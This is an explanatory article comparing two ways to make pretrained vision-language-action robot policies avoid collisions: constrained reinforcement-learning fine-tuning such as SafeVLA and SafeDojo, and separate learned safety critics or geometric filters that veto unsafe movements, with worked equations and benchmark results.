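# Separate safety critics and constrained fine-tuning for pretrained robot policies

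## Two places to put safety in a pretrained robot policy

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Given "put the bowl on the plate" and the current images, it outputs a stream of small commands, such as moving the hand two centimetres or closing the gripper. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that modern VLA policies share: an image encoder, a large language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into robot commands.

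These networks are large. OpenVLA, the open model that most of the attack and defence studies in the survey used, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). The company Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 from a language model with 4 billion parameters and a motion generator with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales the approach to 552 billion parameters.

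Training runs in stages. Developers first train the encoder and the language model on images and text from the internet. They then continue on robot demonstrations, many of them recordings of a person steering an arm through a task. One such collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The network learns to imitate them by minimising what roboticists call the behaviour cloning loss:

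$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $o_{\le t}$ is all camera and joint-sensor readings up to step $t$, $l$ is the instruction, and $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at step $t$. The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the demonstrator's action. No term in the loss measures how the action affects the rest of the room.

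Many policies also output several actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the network processes a new image. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of ten lasts half a second, during which the policy does not react to anything that moves.

### A bowl, a plate and a glass

Suppose the arm has to put a bowl on a plate, and a glass stands between the two. The table was mostly clear in the demonstrations, so reaching directly for the plate was harmless, and the policy reproduces that motion. The arm puts the bowl on the plate, but its forearm knocks the glass off the table on the way. A benchmark that checks only the bowl's final position counts this as a success.

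*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes almost the same accident and measures how common it is for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. It uses SafeLIBERO, a benchmark introduced in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Objects in the older LIBERO benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks rarely stand in the arm's way, so SafeLIBERO adds everyday objects as obstacles, near the target or directly in the path of movement, in 32 scenes with 50 episodes each. In Agarwal's run, π0.5 completed the task in 60.00% of episodes and disturbed the obstacle in 83.44%. Its safe success rate, the share of episodes in which it completed the task without a collision, was only 15.06%. So in about three out of four successful episodes, the robot hit or shifted the obstacle.

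The collision criterion is strict, counting a displacement of just one millimetre, but this does not explain the result, because the median displacement was 147.7 mm and more than nine in ten episodes exceeded 10 mm. Other groups also got similar numbers for the same policy on the same benchmark. Agarwal's figures imply that 16.6% of episodes were free of collision, while Hu and colleagues found 17.1%, and Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, found 23.1%. However, researchers arranged these scenes to provoke collisions, so the results can't be used to estimate the accident rate in an ordinary kitchen.

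A policy trained on collision-free demonstrations can still collide. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 such demonstrations with a motion planner and trained several VLA policies on them. With 500 demonstrations per task, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of trials involving unfamiliar objects in a simulated human hand, down only slightly from 12.7% with 50. This kind of imitation shows the network only good trajectories, so it needs another signal to learn that a particular trajectory is bad.

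### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

A reward is a number that goes up with progress on the task, for example 1 when the bowl rests on the plate. A cost is a separate number for unsafe events, for example 1 at the step where the glass topples and 0 otherwise. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method that trains VLA policies inside a learned video simulator, keeps the two separate because an arm can place the bowl but topple the glass, or hover safely without ever placing the bowl.

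Folding both into one score forces the designer to guess an exchange rate. With a reward of 1 for the bowl and a penalty of 0.3 for the glass, toppling the glass on the way to a finished task still nets 0.7, which beats waiting. Raise the penalty far enough and the arm may learn to stay away from the table. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the exchange rate with a budget:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

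The goal is to find the weights $\theta$ that give the highest expected total reward $r$ among those whose expected total cost $c$ stays within the budget $d$. The factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later events count for less. Training methods usually enforce the budget through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls when it does not.

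The constraint limits expected cost, so if each toppled glass costs 1 and we ignore discounting, a budget of 0.1 permits a policy that topples the glass in one episode out of ten. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) criticizes the standard approach mainly for limiting this average without determining whether the robot's current trajectory can still end safely. A budget of zero is stricter in principle, but training estimates the average from a finite number of episodes, which may not include a rare accident.

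### Where the safety signal goes

The cost can act before deployment, on the weights, or a separate component can act at run time, on each movement.

```
Constrained fine-tuning, before deployment

  pretrained policy -> practice episodes -> reward and cost
          ^                                       |
          +------------ new weights <-------------+

External safety layer, at run time

  images + instruction -> frozen policy -> proposed chunk


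|
  images ------------------------------> critic or filter -> motors
```

In constrained fine-tuning, the pretrained policy attempts the bowl task repeatedly, usually in simulation, where a broken glass does no harm. Episodes in which the glass falls incur a cost, and training adjusts the weights until the total stays within the budget. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the CMDP to VLA policies in this way. After training, the robot runs only this network, so if it still outputs a motion toward the glass, no other component can block the command before it reaches the motors.

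With an external layer, the policy's weights stay frozen, so the policy may propose chunks that are as unsafe as before. A second component receives each chunk along with information about the scene, and only what it lets through reaches the motors.

A safety critic is a learned model that estimates how likely an action or the current state is to lead to an unsafe event. Unlike a collision detector, it predicts events that haven't happened yet. If the hand is moving towards the glass too fast to stop, a good critic identifies the state as unsafe before they touch. Tayal and Nambi train their critic to output zero or more if some continuation avoids all future violations, and a negative value if every continuation leads to one. Other critics output a probability of failure instead.

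A safety filter is any component between the policy and the motors that can reject or alter an action. A critic can serve as a safety filter once its score has a threshold. A veto is the filter's rejection of a proposed action, and recovery is whatever the robot does next to return to a state from which it can safely continue.

A filter also needs a way to recover after a veto. If it vetoes the reach and the arm halts with the bowl in the air, the glass is intact but the task isn't done. The next images look almost the same as the last ones, so the policy will probably propose almost the same reach again. When its verifier rejects an action chunk, *Pre-VLA* (2026) draws a new one from the policy or picks a fallback action. *SafeLoop* (2026) returns the arm to an earlier safe waypoint, and the older Recovery RL hands control to a second learned policy.

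### Learned critics and geometric filters

Researchers use "safety layer" for two quite different kinds of component, and evidence about one doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

A learned critic is trained on examples of what went wrong. The verifier in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is a small network that takes the proposed actions and image features from the frozen policy's own encoder, and outputs a failure score. Every decision in an episode gets the same training label, which is whether the episode ended in failure. This makes data easy to collect, but the score then reflects only what the benchmark counts as failure. If the bowl lands on the plate but a glass falls, the episode counts as a success unless the benchmark's success criterion includes the glass. A critic trained on task failure can therefore serve as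 a safety critic only if its labels account for the hazard.

A geometric filter computes its answer from positions and shapes. In the AEGIS system of Hu and colleagues, a vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply its position. The software then wraps the glass in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another. A control barrier function (CBF), written $h$, measures the clearance between them and is positive while they are apart. At each step the filter solves for the command closest to the policy's own, subject to the condition that the clearance does not shrink too fast:

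$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha\, h$$

Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10. The gap may then close at up to 50 centimetres a second when the clearance is five centimetres, at up to 10 when it is one centimetre, and not at all when it is zero. The filter passes the policy's command unchanged far from the glass and changes the path close to it.

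The attraction of a geometric filter is its mathematical guarantee that the hand never touches the glass, provided the ellipsoids really enclose both and the hand starts out clear. The main difficulty is enclosing them correctly. Neural networks estimate the glass's position, so a geometric filter also depends on learned perception, and Hu and colleagues trace their remaining collisions mainly to misidentified or badly located obstacles. Their guarantee also covers only the hand, while in the example the forearm hit the glass. Agarwal adds ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm, and reports that in six of 624 episodes the filter guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model gave it the wrong name.

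Geometric filters also differ in what they do when no safe command exists. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) triggers an emergency stop, while Agarwal's executes the policy's original command and logs the event. Agarwal's fallback is not apparent from the headline collision rates.

Geometry is little help with hazards that don't reduce to distance, such as a slipping grip or water about to spill. A learned critic could cover those, given examples, but it comes with no guarantee. Some external layers use neither approach. *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a small policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that follows the frozen policy's motion as a reference and steers around obstacles itself.

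Safety critics can also be used in fine-tuning rather than as an external check. Tayal and Nambi train a safety critic, then use it during fine-tuning to sort states into two groups. In states the critic rates as safe, the policy learns from task reward alone, and in the rest it learns only to move towards safety. The robot then runs the fine-tuned policy without any runtime check. *SafeDojo* also uses a learned safety head to supply costs during training, by predicting contact for each proposed chunk.

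### Five questions for comparing them

Five questions decide which arrangement is preferable for a given robot.

- How much of the original skill survives? Fine-tuning changes the weights behind everything the policy can do, including tasks that have nothing to do with glasses. A filter leaves the weights alone but can still damage performance. Hu and colleagues saw arms avoid the obstacle, end up higher above the table than the training data usually went, and then fail to find their way back to the goal.
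- What does it cost to compute, and when? Hu and colleagues call the cost of retraining prohibitive. But a developer pays it once per policy, while an external layer uses computing power and time at every step for as long as the robot runs.
- How easily can an operator replace the safety part, or keep it when a new policy arrives? Agarwal's filter acts only on the commanded motion of the hand, so it should fit any policy that outputs such commands. The low-latency verifier takes its input from inside one policy's image encoder, and a policy with a different encoder would presumably need a newly trained verifier.
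- Can anyone inspect it? A geometric filter can record the clearance that triggered each correction. A critic yields a score that engineers can log and test against outcomes, though the reasons for the score are buried in a network. After fine-tuning there is no separate safety part to examine, and an inspector can only test how the whole policy behaves.
- Does the critic grasp the scene well enough to overrule the policy? The final layers of the low-latency verifier are 128 and 64 units wide, and the policies it is meant to check have billions of parameters. Reusing the policy's own image features narrows that gap. But the verifier receives no instruction text, so it has to distinguish a glass in the way from a glass that the person asked for using only the images and the proposed movement.

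## Training safety costs into the policy

SafeVLA takes a robot policy that can already find and pick up objects and trains it further in simulated houses to cause fewer accidents. Zhang and colleagues took the starting policy from *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which taught a wheeled robot with one arm to do household tasks by imitating a planner rather than human demonstrations. The planner had full knowledge of each simulated house and computed the shortest path to the object. The network learned to copy the planner from two camera images and a written instruction. At each step it picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres forward, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, or moving the arm by 2 or 10 centimetres.

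SafeVLA trains a small policy, with a three-layer transformer encoder and a three-layer transformer decoder, both of width 512, on top of pretrained image and text encoders. It contains no large language model. The paper gives no parameter count, but transformer layers of this width usually have 3 to 3.5 million weights each, which puts the trained part at roughly 20 million, or about 1/350 the size of OpenVLA. A later policy adapted from SPOC, in *MolmoB0T* (2026), has 108 million trainable parameters. SafeVLA's results are therefore good evidence about constrained fine-tuning as a method, but only indirect evidence about policies with billions of parameters.

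### Five hazards as yes/no tests

Constrained training needs a cost at every step, so somebody has to define what counts as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues wrote five tests that the simulator can answer with yes or no:

- Corner: the robot has just collided, and the spots it can reach nearby are few compared with the spots it can't.
- Blind spot: the robot hits an object that is missing from the current images but appeared in recent ones.
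- Fragile collection: objects in a dense cluster move or fall, and the robot is touching them.
- Critical point: an unstable object, such as a knife balanced on a table edge, moves or falls. To find the unstable objects, the simulator gives every object a tiny push, notes which ones shift, and then restores the scene.
- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches anything on a list of prohibited objects, which includes handsaws and gas.

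Each violation has a cost of 1. The blind spot, fragile collection and critical point tests each cover a stretch of time and assign the whole cost to its last step. If the robot bumps a table and a knife slides off a moment later, the cost falls on the later step, and training has to attribute it to the earlier bump. Zhang and colleagues leave better ways of attributing costs to future work.

The tests rely on information that only a simulator has. Nobody can nudge every object in a real kitchen and then put everything back, so training with this kind of cost signal has to happen in simulation. The tests also count every violation equally, so ten bumps against the same door add a cost of 10, while one falling knife adds a cost of 1. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs because severity depends on context, and they describe severity weights as a possible extension.

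A policy can learn from safety costs only if it commits violations during training. SafeVLA therefore draws on 150,000 generated houses and a library of 800,000 3D objects, and targets scenes with narrow corners, crowded shelves and precariously placed items. Its project page shows what happens when a policy without safety training is told to fetch a bowl in such a house. The robot shoves a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly scrapes its arm against a drawer. The run still counts as a success because the robot then picks up the bowl.

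### Two advantages in one loss

Training alternates between collecting experience in simulation and updating the policy. Each update uses 4,096 steps, 128 from each of 32 parallel simulations. For each step, the algorithm estimates two advantages. The reward advantage $\hat A^r$ measures how much better the action was for the task than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. The cost advantage $\hat A^c$ measures how much more safety cost the action led to than usual, so a positive value means the action was less safe.

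Both advantages feed into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Its loss for the reward is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A^r_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.9,\, 1.1)\, \hat A^r_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability that the new policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Reducing this loss makes good actions more likely, and the clipping removes the incentive to raise any action's probability by more than 10% in one correction. The cost loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ has the same form with $\hat A^c$ in place of $\hat A^r$. SafeVLA combines them with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

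$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big[\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_C\big]$$

Apart from the clipping, this amounts to giving every action a single advantage of $(\hat A^r - \lambda \hat A^c)/(1+\lambda)$.

Suppose the robot can drive straight past a table with a glass on its edge, or take a detour. Driving straight has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1.0, because it often knocks the glass down. The detour has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of −0.2. At SafeVLA's starting multiplier of 0.001, the combined advantages are about 0.50 for driving straight and 0.20 for the detour, so training favours driving straight. At a multiplier of 0.35, they are 0.11 and 0.20, so training favours the detour. The preference switches at a multiplier of 0.25, which training will reach automatically if the robot keeps knocking glasses down too often.

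Reinforcement learning can easily ruin a pretrained policy. *FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the same SPOC policy with PPO for task success alone. Raising the learning rate tenfold, or restoring PPO's usual bonus for random exploration, reduced success on the fetching task to zero. SafeVLA keeps FLaRe's small learning rate and omits the exploration bonus. FLaRe is also SafeVLA's main baseline, since the two methods start from the same policy and differ mainly in how they treat safety costs.

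### One multiplier update, with numbers

After each round of practice, SafeVLA compares the measured average cost per episode, $J_C$, with the budget $b$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(J_C - b)$$

Zhang and colleagues set the budget to 20% of the cost that FLaRe settles at. For the task of finding an object, FLaRe's cost is 11.60, so the budget is 2.32. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.035. If the first round of practice measures an average cost of 12.32, the excess is 10.00 and the multiplier rises by 0.35:

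$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = 0.001 + 0.035 \times (12.32 - 2.32) = 0.351$$

The reward's share of the loss then drops from nearly 100% to $1/1.351$, or 74%, and cost makes up the other 26%. If the next round's measurement is 12.32 again, the multiplier rises to 0.701.

The multiplier falls much more slowly than it rises. Once the average cost reaches 1.85, the policy is 0.47 under budget and each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.016, so it takes about 21 updates to undo the increase from the first one. This fits the training curves that Zhang and colleagues describe. The cost usually falls below the limit within about a million steps (roughly 250 updates), the multiplier rises quickly at first and then takes a long time to settle, and task success keeps improving slowly.

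SafeVLA's code may not follow the published formula exactly. It builds partly on OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which also uses OmniSafe, updates its multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Adam's first step is the same size whether the policy is slightly or far over budget. If SafeVLA's code also uses Adam, the multiplier would still rise at the first update, but by 0.035 instead of 0.35.

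### Results against reward-only training

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in houses they had not trained in, with about 200 episodes per task. In the table, success is the share of completed tasks, whether or not anything broke, and cost is the average total violations per episode.

| Method | Find an object: success / cost | Pick up an object: success / cost | Find and pick up: success / cost |
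|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 43.0% / 13.50 | 86.0% / 10.29 | 14.0% / 13.97 |
| FLaRe (reward only) | 82.2% / 12.36 | 91.2% / 7.08 | 60.5% / 43.36 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.76 | 91.8% / 7.50 | 45.0% / 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.08 |

SafeVLA's headline results are an 83.58% lower cost than FLaRe and a 3.85% higher success rate. The cost figure compares total cost across the three tasks, which was 62.80 for FLaRe and 10.31 for SafeVLA. The reduction on each task is between 81% and 95%. The success figure is a relative gain of about three percentage points. The constraint didn't reduce success on these tasks. However, each task had its own training run, so the table can't show whether a policy trained on safe fetching kept its other skills.

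The result is less sweeping than the headline suggests, because SafeVLA still averages about eight violations per episode on the hardest task. This roughly matches the method's budget, since 20% of FLaRe's test cost on that task would be 8.67. A policy can meet a budget set relative to a very unsafe baseline and still be quite unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues also break the cost down by hazard type. Corners and blind spots account for 96% of FLaRe's total (11.52 out of 12.01), so most of SafeVLA's improvement comes from bumping into walls, doors and furniture less often. The rarer hazards mostly improved as well. From FLaRe to SafeVLA, the cost per episode fell from 0.25 to 0.025 for fragile collections and from 0.22 to 0.055 for critical points. But it rose from 0.020 to 0.065 for dangerous equipment. The counts are tiny (4 contacts against 13, if the breakdown covers 200 episodes), so this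 could be noise. Still, when all violations have equal cost, the training objective gives little weight to a rare but serious hazard compared with hundreds of bumps.

### What the gains depend on

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hazard-rich scenes matter by training in simple one-room scenes instead, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. The average cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, slightly worse than FLaRe with a fixed penalty, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The constraint can evidently do little about hazards that the robot never meets in training. However, a policy trained in single rooms also gets no practice searching a whole house, which probably explains much of the drop in success and perhaps part of the extra cost.

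The evidence for the adaptive multiplier is more mixed. SafeVLA tested several fixed penalty weights, and none that met the cost limit matched the adaptive version's success rate. In the table above, a fixed penalty also lowered success by 15 percentage points on the combined task and didn't reduce violations on the pick-up task. But Hu, Hendrix and colleagues got a much better result from a fixed penalty. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward per collision and trained for another six hours. Collisions per episode on the fetching task dropped from 10.0 to 3.1, and success barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.7%. They counted only collisions and didn't use SafeVLA's hazard scenes, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, a fixed penalty can evidently work when its weight suits the task.

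The choice of constrained algorithm matters less. Zhang and colleagues replaced the plain update with two variants. PID-Lagrangian also reacts to how fast the cost is changing, and Augmented-Lagrangian adds an extra penalty for exceeding the budget. Both stayed far below FLaRe's cost on every task, although Augmented-Lagrangian ended at 3.33 on the object-finding task, above the budget of 2.32. Tightening the budget from 50% to 20% to 10% of FLaRe's cost lowered the measured cost each time, with a slight loss of success at 10%.

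### New hazards, changed visuals and impossible tasks

A policy could in principle learn to avoid only the five listed hazards. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 review records of unsafe behaviour and propose new categories, from which they picked five: electrical appliances, pointless repetitive movement, doors, falling objects and walls. SafeVLA's violations in these categories total 0.53 per episode, compared with 8.15 for FLaRe (the sum of the paper's five entries, although it prints the total as 11.14).

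This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that the original five tests also flagged between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category, so the policy's training had already covered most of these events. For example, a robot that gets stuck in a doorway and keeps hitting the door violates both the new door test and the old corner test.

The tests with changed visuals are more informative. Zhang and colleagues altered the colours, the lighting, the object materials, or all three. On the object-finding task, the cost rose from 1.85 to between 2.49 and 3.21, and success fell modestly, from 86.5% to between 80% and 84%. The cost was still far below FLaRe's 12.36 under normal conditions, but all four variants exceeded the training budget of 2.32. The budget applies to scenes from the training distribution, and nothing adjusts the policy when the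 scenes change. The combined task was affected more, with its cost reaching 15.34 under changed colours.

Encouragingly, SafeVLA's safety cost stayed low when the instructions were altered. Garbled text cut its success rate to 29.6% but raised its cost only to 2.55. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, SafeVLA's cost reached 2.51, while FLaRe's more than tripled to 41.48.

SafeVLA also tests the policies on tasks that none of them could complete, with unfamiliar goals and instructions. The average safety cost on these tasks was 2.20 for SafeVLA, 14.63 for SPOC and 71.68 for FLaRe. SafeVLA tends to explore for a while and then mostly stop moving, while FLaRe keeps colliding with things. In one example on the project page, the baseline drives into a harpoon and tries to turn while still touching it. The low cost on impossible tasks is probably the paper's strongest result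 for practical purposes, because a household robot will regularly get requests it can't fulfil, and a policy trained only on task reward has no incentive to stop safely when it can't succeed.

Evidence from real robots is limited. Zhang and colleagues deployed a policy for the pick-up task on a two-armed robot, using a separate pose estimator to convert camera images into object positions. They show videos of the robot avoiding obstacles but report no trial counts.

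### What a budget on the average allows

Very different policies can have the same average cost. If 98 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 2 have a cost of 100, the average is 2, the same as for a policy with a cost of exactly 2 in every episode. That average is under the budget of 2.32, so in both cases the multiplier update lowers the weight on safety by $0.035 \times 0.32 = 0.011$. The cost advantage still discourages the particular actions that led to the two episodes with a cost of 100, but with a shrinking weight.

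Tayal and Nambi object to this weakness. How much it matters for SafeVLA depends on its cost distribution in practice.

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA had no test episodes with a safety cost above 10, and that the cost of its worst episode was 1/35 that of FLaRe's worst. Constrained training therefore reduced the extreme costs here as well as the average, even though the objective doesn't require it. A plausible reason is that in FLaRe's extreme episodes the robot gets stuck and collides repeatedly, a failure that occurs often during training. Rare, sudden accidents would be harder to prevent this way.

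This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, it can hardly hold for the combined task. If the average cost there is 8.08, a maximum of 10 would require nearly every episode to have a cost close to 10. The claim presumably describes the object-finding task. Second, even if 1.5% of episodes were extreme, a run of 200 would contain none about one time in twenty. At that rate, a robot that does 20 tasks a day would have a bad accident every three or four days.

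The average also doesn't show how many episodes had no violations. When Tayal and Nambi ran SafeVLA on the same benchmark, 59% of navigation episodes and 34% of fetching episodes succeeded without a violation. SafeVLA reports success rates of 86.5% for navigation and 63.7% for fetching, but these include successful episodes with violations.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could address this by constraining the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst episodes. If the average covers the worst 5% of episodes, the policy with two disasters would score $(100 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 40$ and the steady policy would score 2, so a budget of 2.32 would reject the first and accept the second. However, the estimate would be much noisier because it would rest on a handful of episodes per round of practice.

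### Constrained training inside a learned video model

SafeVLA's policy has to commit violations to learn from them, and it needs a simulator that can detect them throughout training. *SafeDojo* has its policy practice in a video model instead. That policy is also much larger, a 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA that controls a robot arm at a table.

The process starts with 1,500 trajectories for each group of four tasks, recorded in the SafeLIBERO simulator, half of which contain collisions. These recordings train a world model and a safety head. The world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters that takes recent images, the instruction and the next eight robot movements, and predicts the eight images that should follow. The safety head is a network with 1 million parameters that takes the video model's internal representation of the current scene and the same eight movements,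 and outputs a probability of contact for each movement. A third network, with 86 million parameters, is used to detect from the generated images whether the task is done.

The policy then trains in the video model instead of the simulator. It proposes a chunk of eight movements, the video model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses them to propose the next chunk, for up to 240 steps (512 on the longest tasks). Any collisions during this training happen only in generated video, so the method needs no unsafe experience beyond the 750 recorded collisions per group of tasks.

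Each imagined trajectory gets a reward, the average of the task scores over all steps, and a cost, the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities. The cost uses only the highest values because collisions are short. If the arm has a contact probability of 0.9 for 16 steps and 0 for the other 224, the average over the whole trajectory is 0.06, which looks harmless, while the average of the top 16 is 0.9.

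*SafeDojo* then uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces PPO's learned estimate of the usual outcome with a direct comparison. The policy produces 16 trajectories from the same starting point, and the algorithm scores each one by how far it lies above or below the group's average:

$$\hat A^r_i = \frac{r_i - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \hat A^c_i = \frac{c_i - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \hat A^r_i - \eta\, \hat A^c_i$$

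Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group, and $\eta$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Reward and cost are normalized separately before the multiplier sets their relative weight. The multiplier follows the same update rule as in SafeVLA, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. If the average cost in a group is 0.5, the multiplier rises by $0.05 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.015$.

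That is a small step, and training lasts for only 20 to 100 updates, compared with several thousand in SafeVLA. The multiplier therefore has little time to settle, and its starting value matters a great deal. In a test on one task, the safe success rate was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, and 26% with 0.6. Some hand-tuning is therefore still needed, though an adaptive multiplier should make it unnecessary. In a related test on the same task, switching off the multiplier's adaptation lowered the safe success rate only from 48% to 46%, while removing the safety head lowered it to 38%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a learned cost signal.

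On the obstacle layouts used in training, *SafeDojo* reached a safe success rate of 53.25%, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA's method applied to the same 7-billion-parameter policy. But it needs a separately trained copy of the policy for each task, and its constraint measures accidents less directly than SafeVLA's. SafeVLA limits the average number of violations that a simulator detects, while *SafeDojo* limits the average contact probability that a small network predicts from the video model's representation. That network is fairly accurate, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one) between 0.91 and 0.97 on held-out data. Errors in the generated video can still accumulate from chunk to chunk, and the labels cover only contact, not force or near misses. At the end of training on the test task, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the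 budget, but the *SafeDojo* paper notes that this doesn't establish that the deployed policy satisfies the original constraint.

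## Learning a separate critic and setting its veto

Safety critics that can veto a policy's actions date to 2020, when they were used with small policies that were still learning their tasks. Such a critic is easier to train when it is added to a fully trained VLA policy, but the policy can no longer adapt to the vetoes.

### The risk equation

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, started from an asymmetry. Detecting that a robot has fallen over or dropped something is easy, but nobody can write down in advance every movement that leads there. They therefore had a network learn the connection from experience. Their safety critic estimates the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

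$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. If the glass has already fallen, the risk is 1. In any other state, it is the expected risk one step later, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. Training therefore spreads the risk estimate back from the accident to the movements before it.

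The score is a true probability only when the discount is 1. With a discount of 0.75, an accident that is certain to happen in four steps scores $0.75^4 = 0.32$, and one that is ten steps away scores 0.06. The score thus reflects both how likely an accident is and how soon it would come. (Tayal and Nambi's critic estimates something else, whether any continuation at all stays safe.)

The veto compares this score with a threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several actions from the policy, discard those that score above the threshold and choose among the rest. If all of them score above it, the robot takes the one with the lowest score. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits while random noise disturbed its steps. With a threshold of 0.05 it took a longer route around the pits, and with 0.2 it went straight between them.

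The equation contains the policy's next action, so a critic always measures risk under a particular policy. If the training data include reckless behaviour from early in training, the critic overestimates the risk of even careful actions, because reckless ones follow them. To avoid this, Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on the policy's behaviour with the vetoes switched on.

Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the critic on an easier version of each task, then used it to constrain the policy as it learned a harder version. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, and about three times as often without the critic. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but an unconstrained policy became better at turning it. The researchers also proved that the risk stays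 below the threshold, assuming a perfect critic and training data that cover everything the robot later encounters.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, which a journal published in 2021, used the same kind of critic but handed control to a second policy after a veto:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a^{\text{task}}_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}} \\ a^{\text{rec}}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

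The task policy learns only from reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's score. Constrained training must balance both goals in one network.

The critic needs examples of accidents to learn to predict them, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused some deliberately. For navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task that involved pulling a red block out from among others without toppling any, they used a simple controller to move the gripper towards the red block and added random noise when it got close. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, of which only 363 showed a toppled block. Even 1,000 steps were enough for good results on this task, but skipping the offline training made the results much worse.

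Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other methods, which build safety into the training objective or the reward. They divided the number of task successes by the number of violations throughout training. Across six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method.

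In these older experiments, each policy learned a single task, mostly from scratch, and the critic for the simpler tasks had only two hidden layers of 256 units. The experiments show that a separate critic and recovery policy can reduce accidents during learning, but supervising a pretrained policy with billions of parameters is a different problem.

Their breakdown of the remaining violations is still useful because it separates those that happened during recovery from those the critic missed. In the block task, more than 95% of violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had triggered recovery, but it failed or started too late. On the surgical robot, every violation followed an action that the critic had let through, so the critic was the weak part when it had to work from real camera images.

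### What changes when the policy is frozen

In both methods from 2020, the policy changes during training, so the critic has to keep adapting to it. With a frozen VLA policy, engineers can record the policy's behaviour once and train the critic on the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem.

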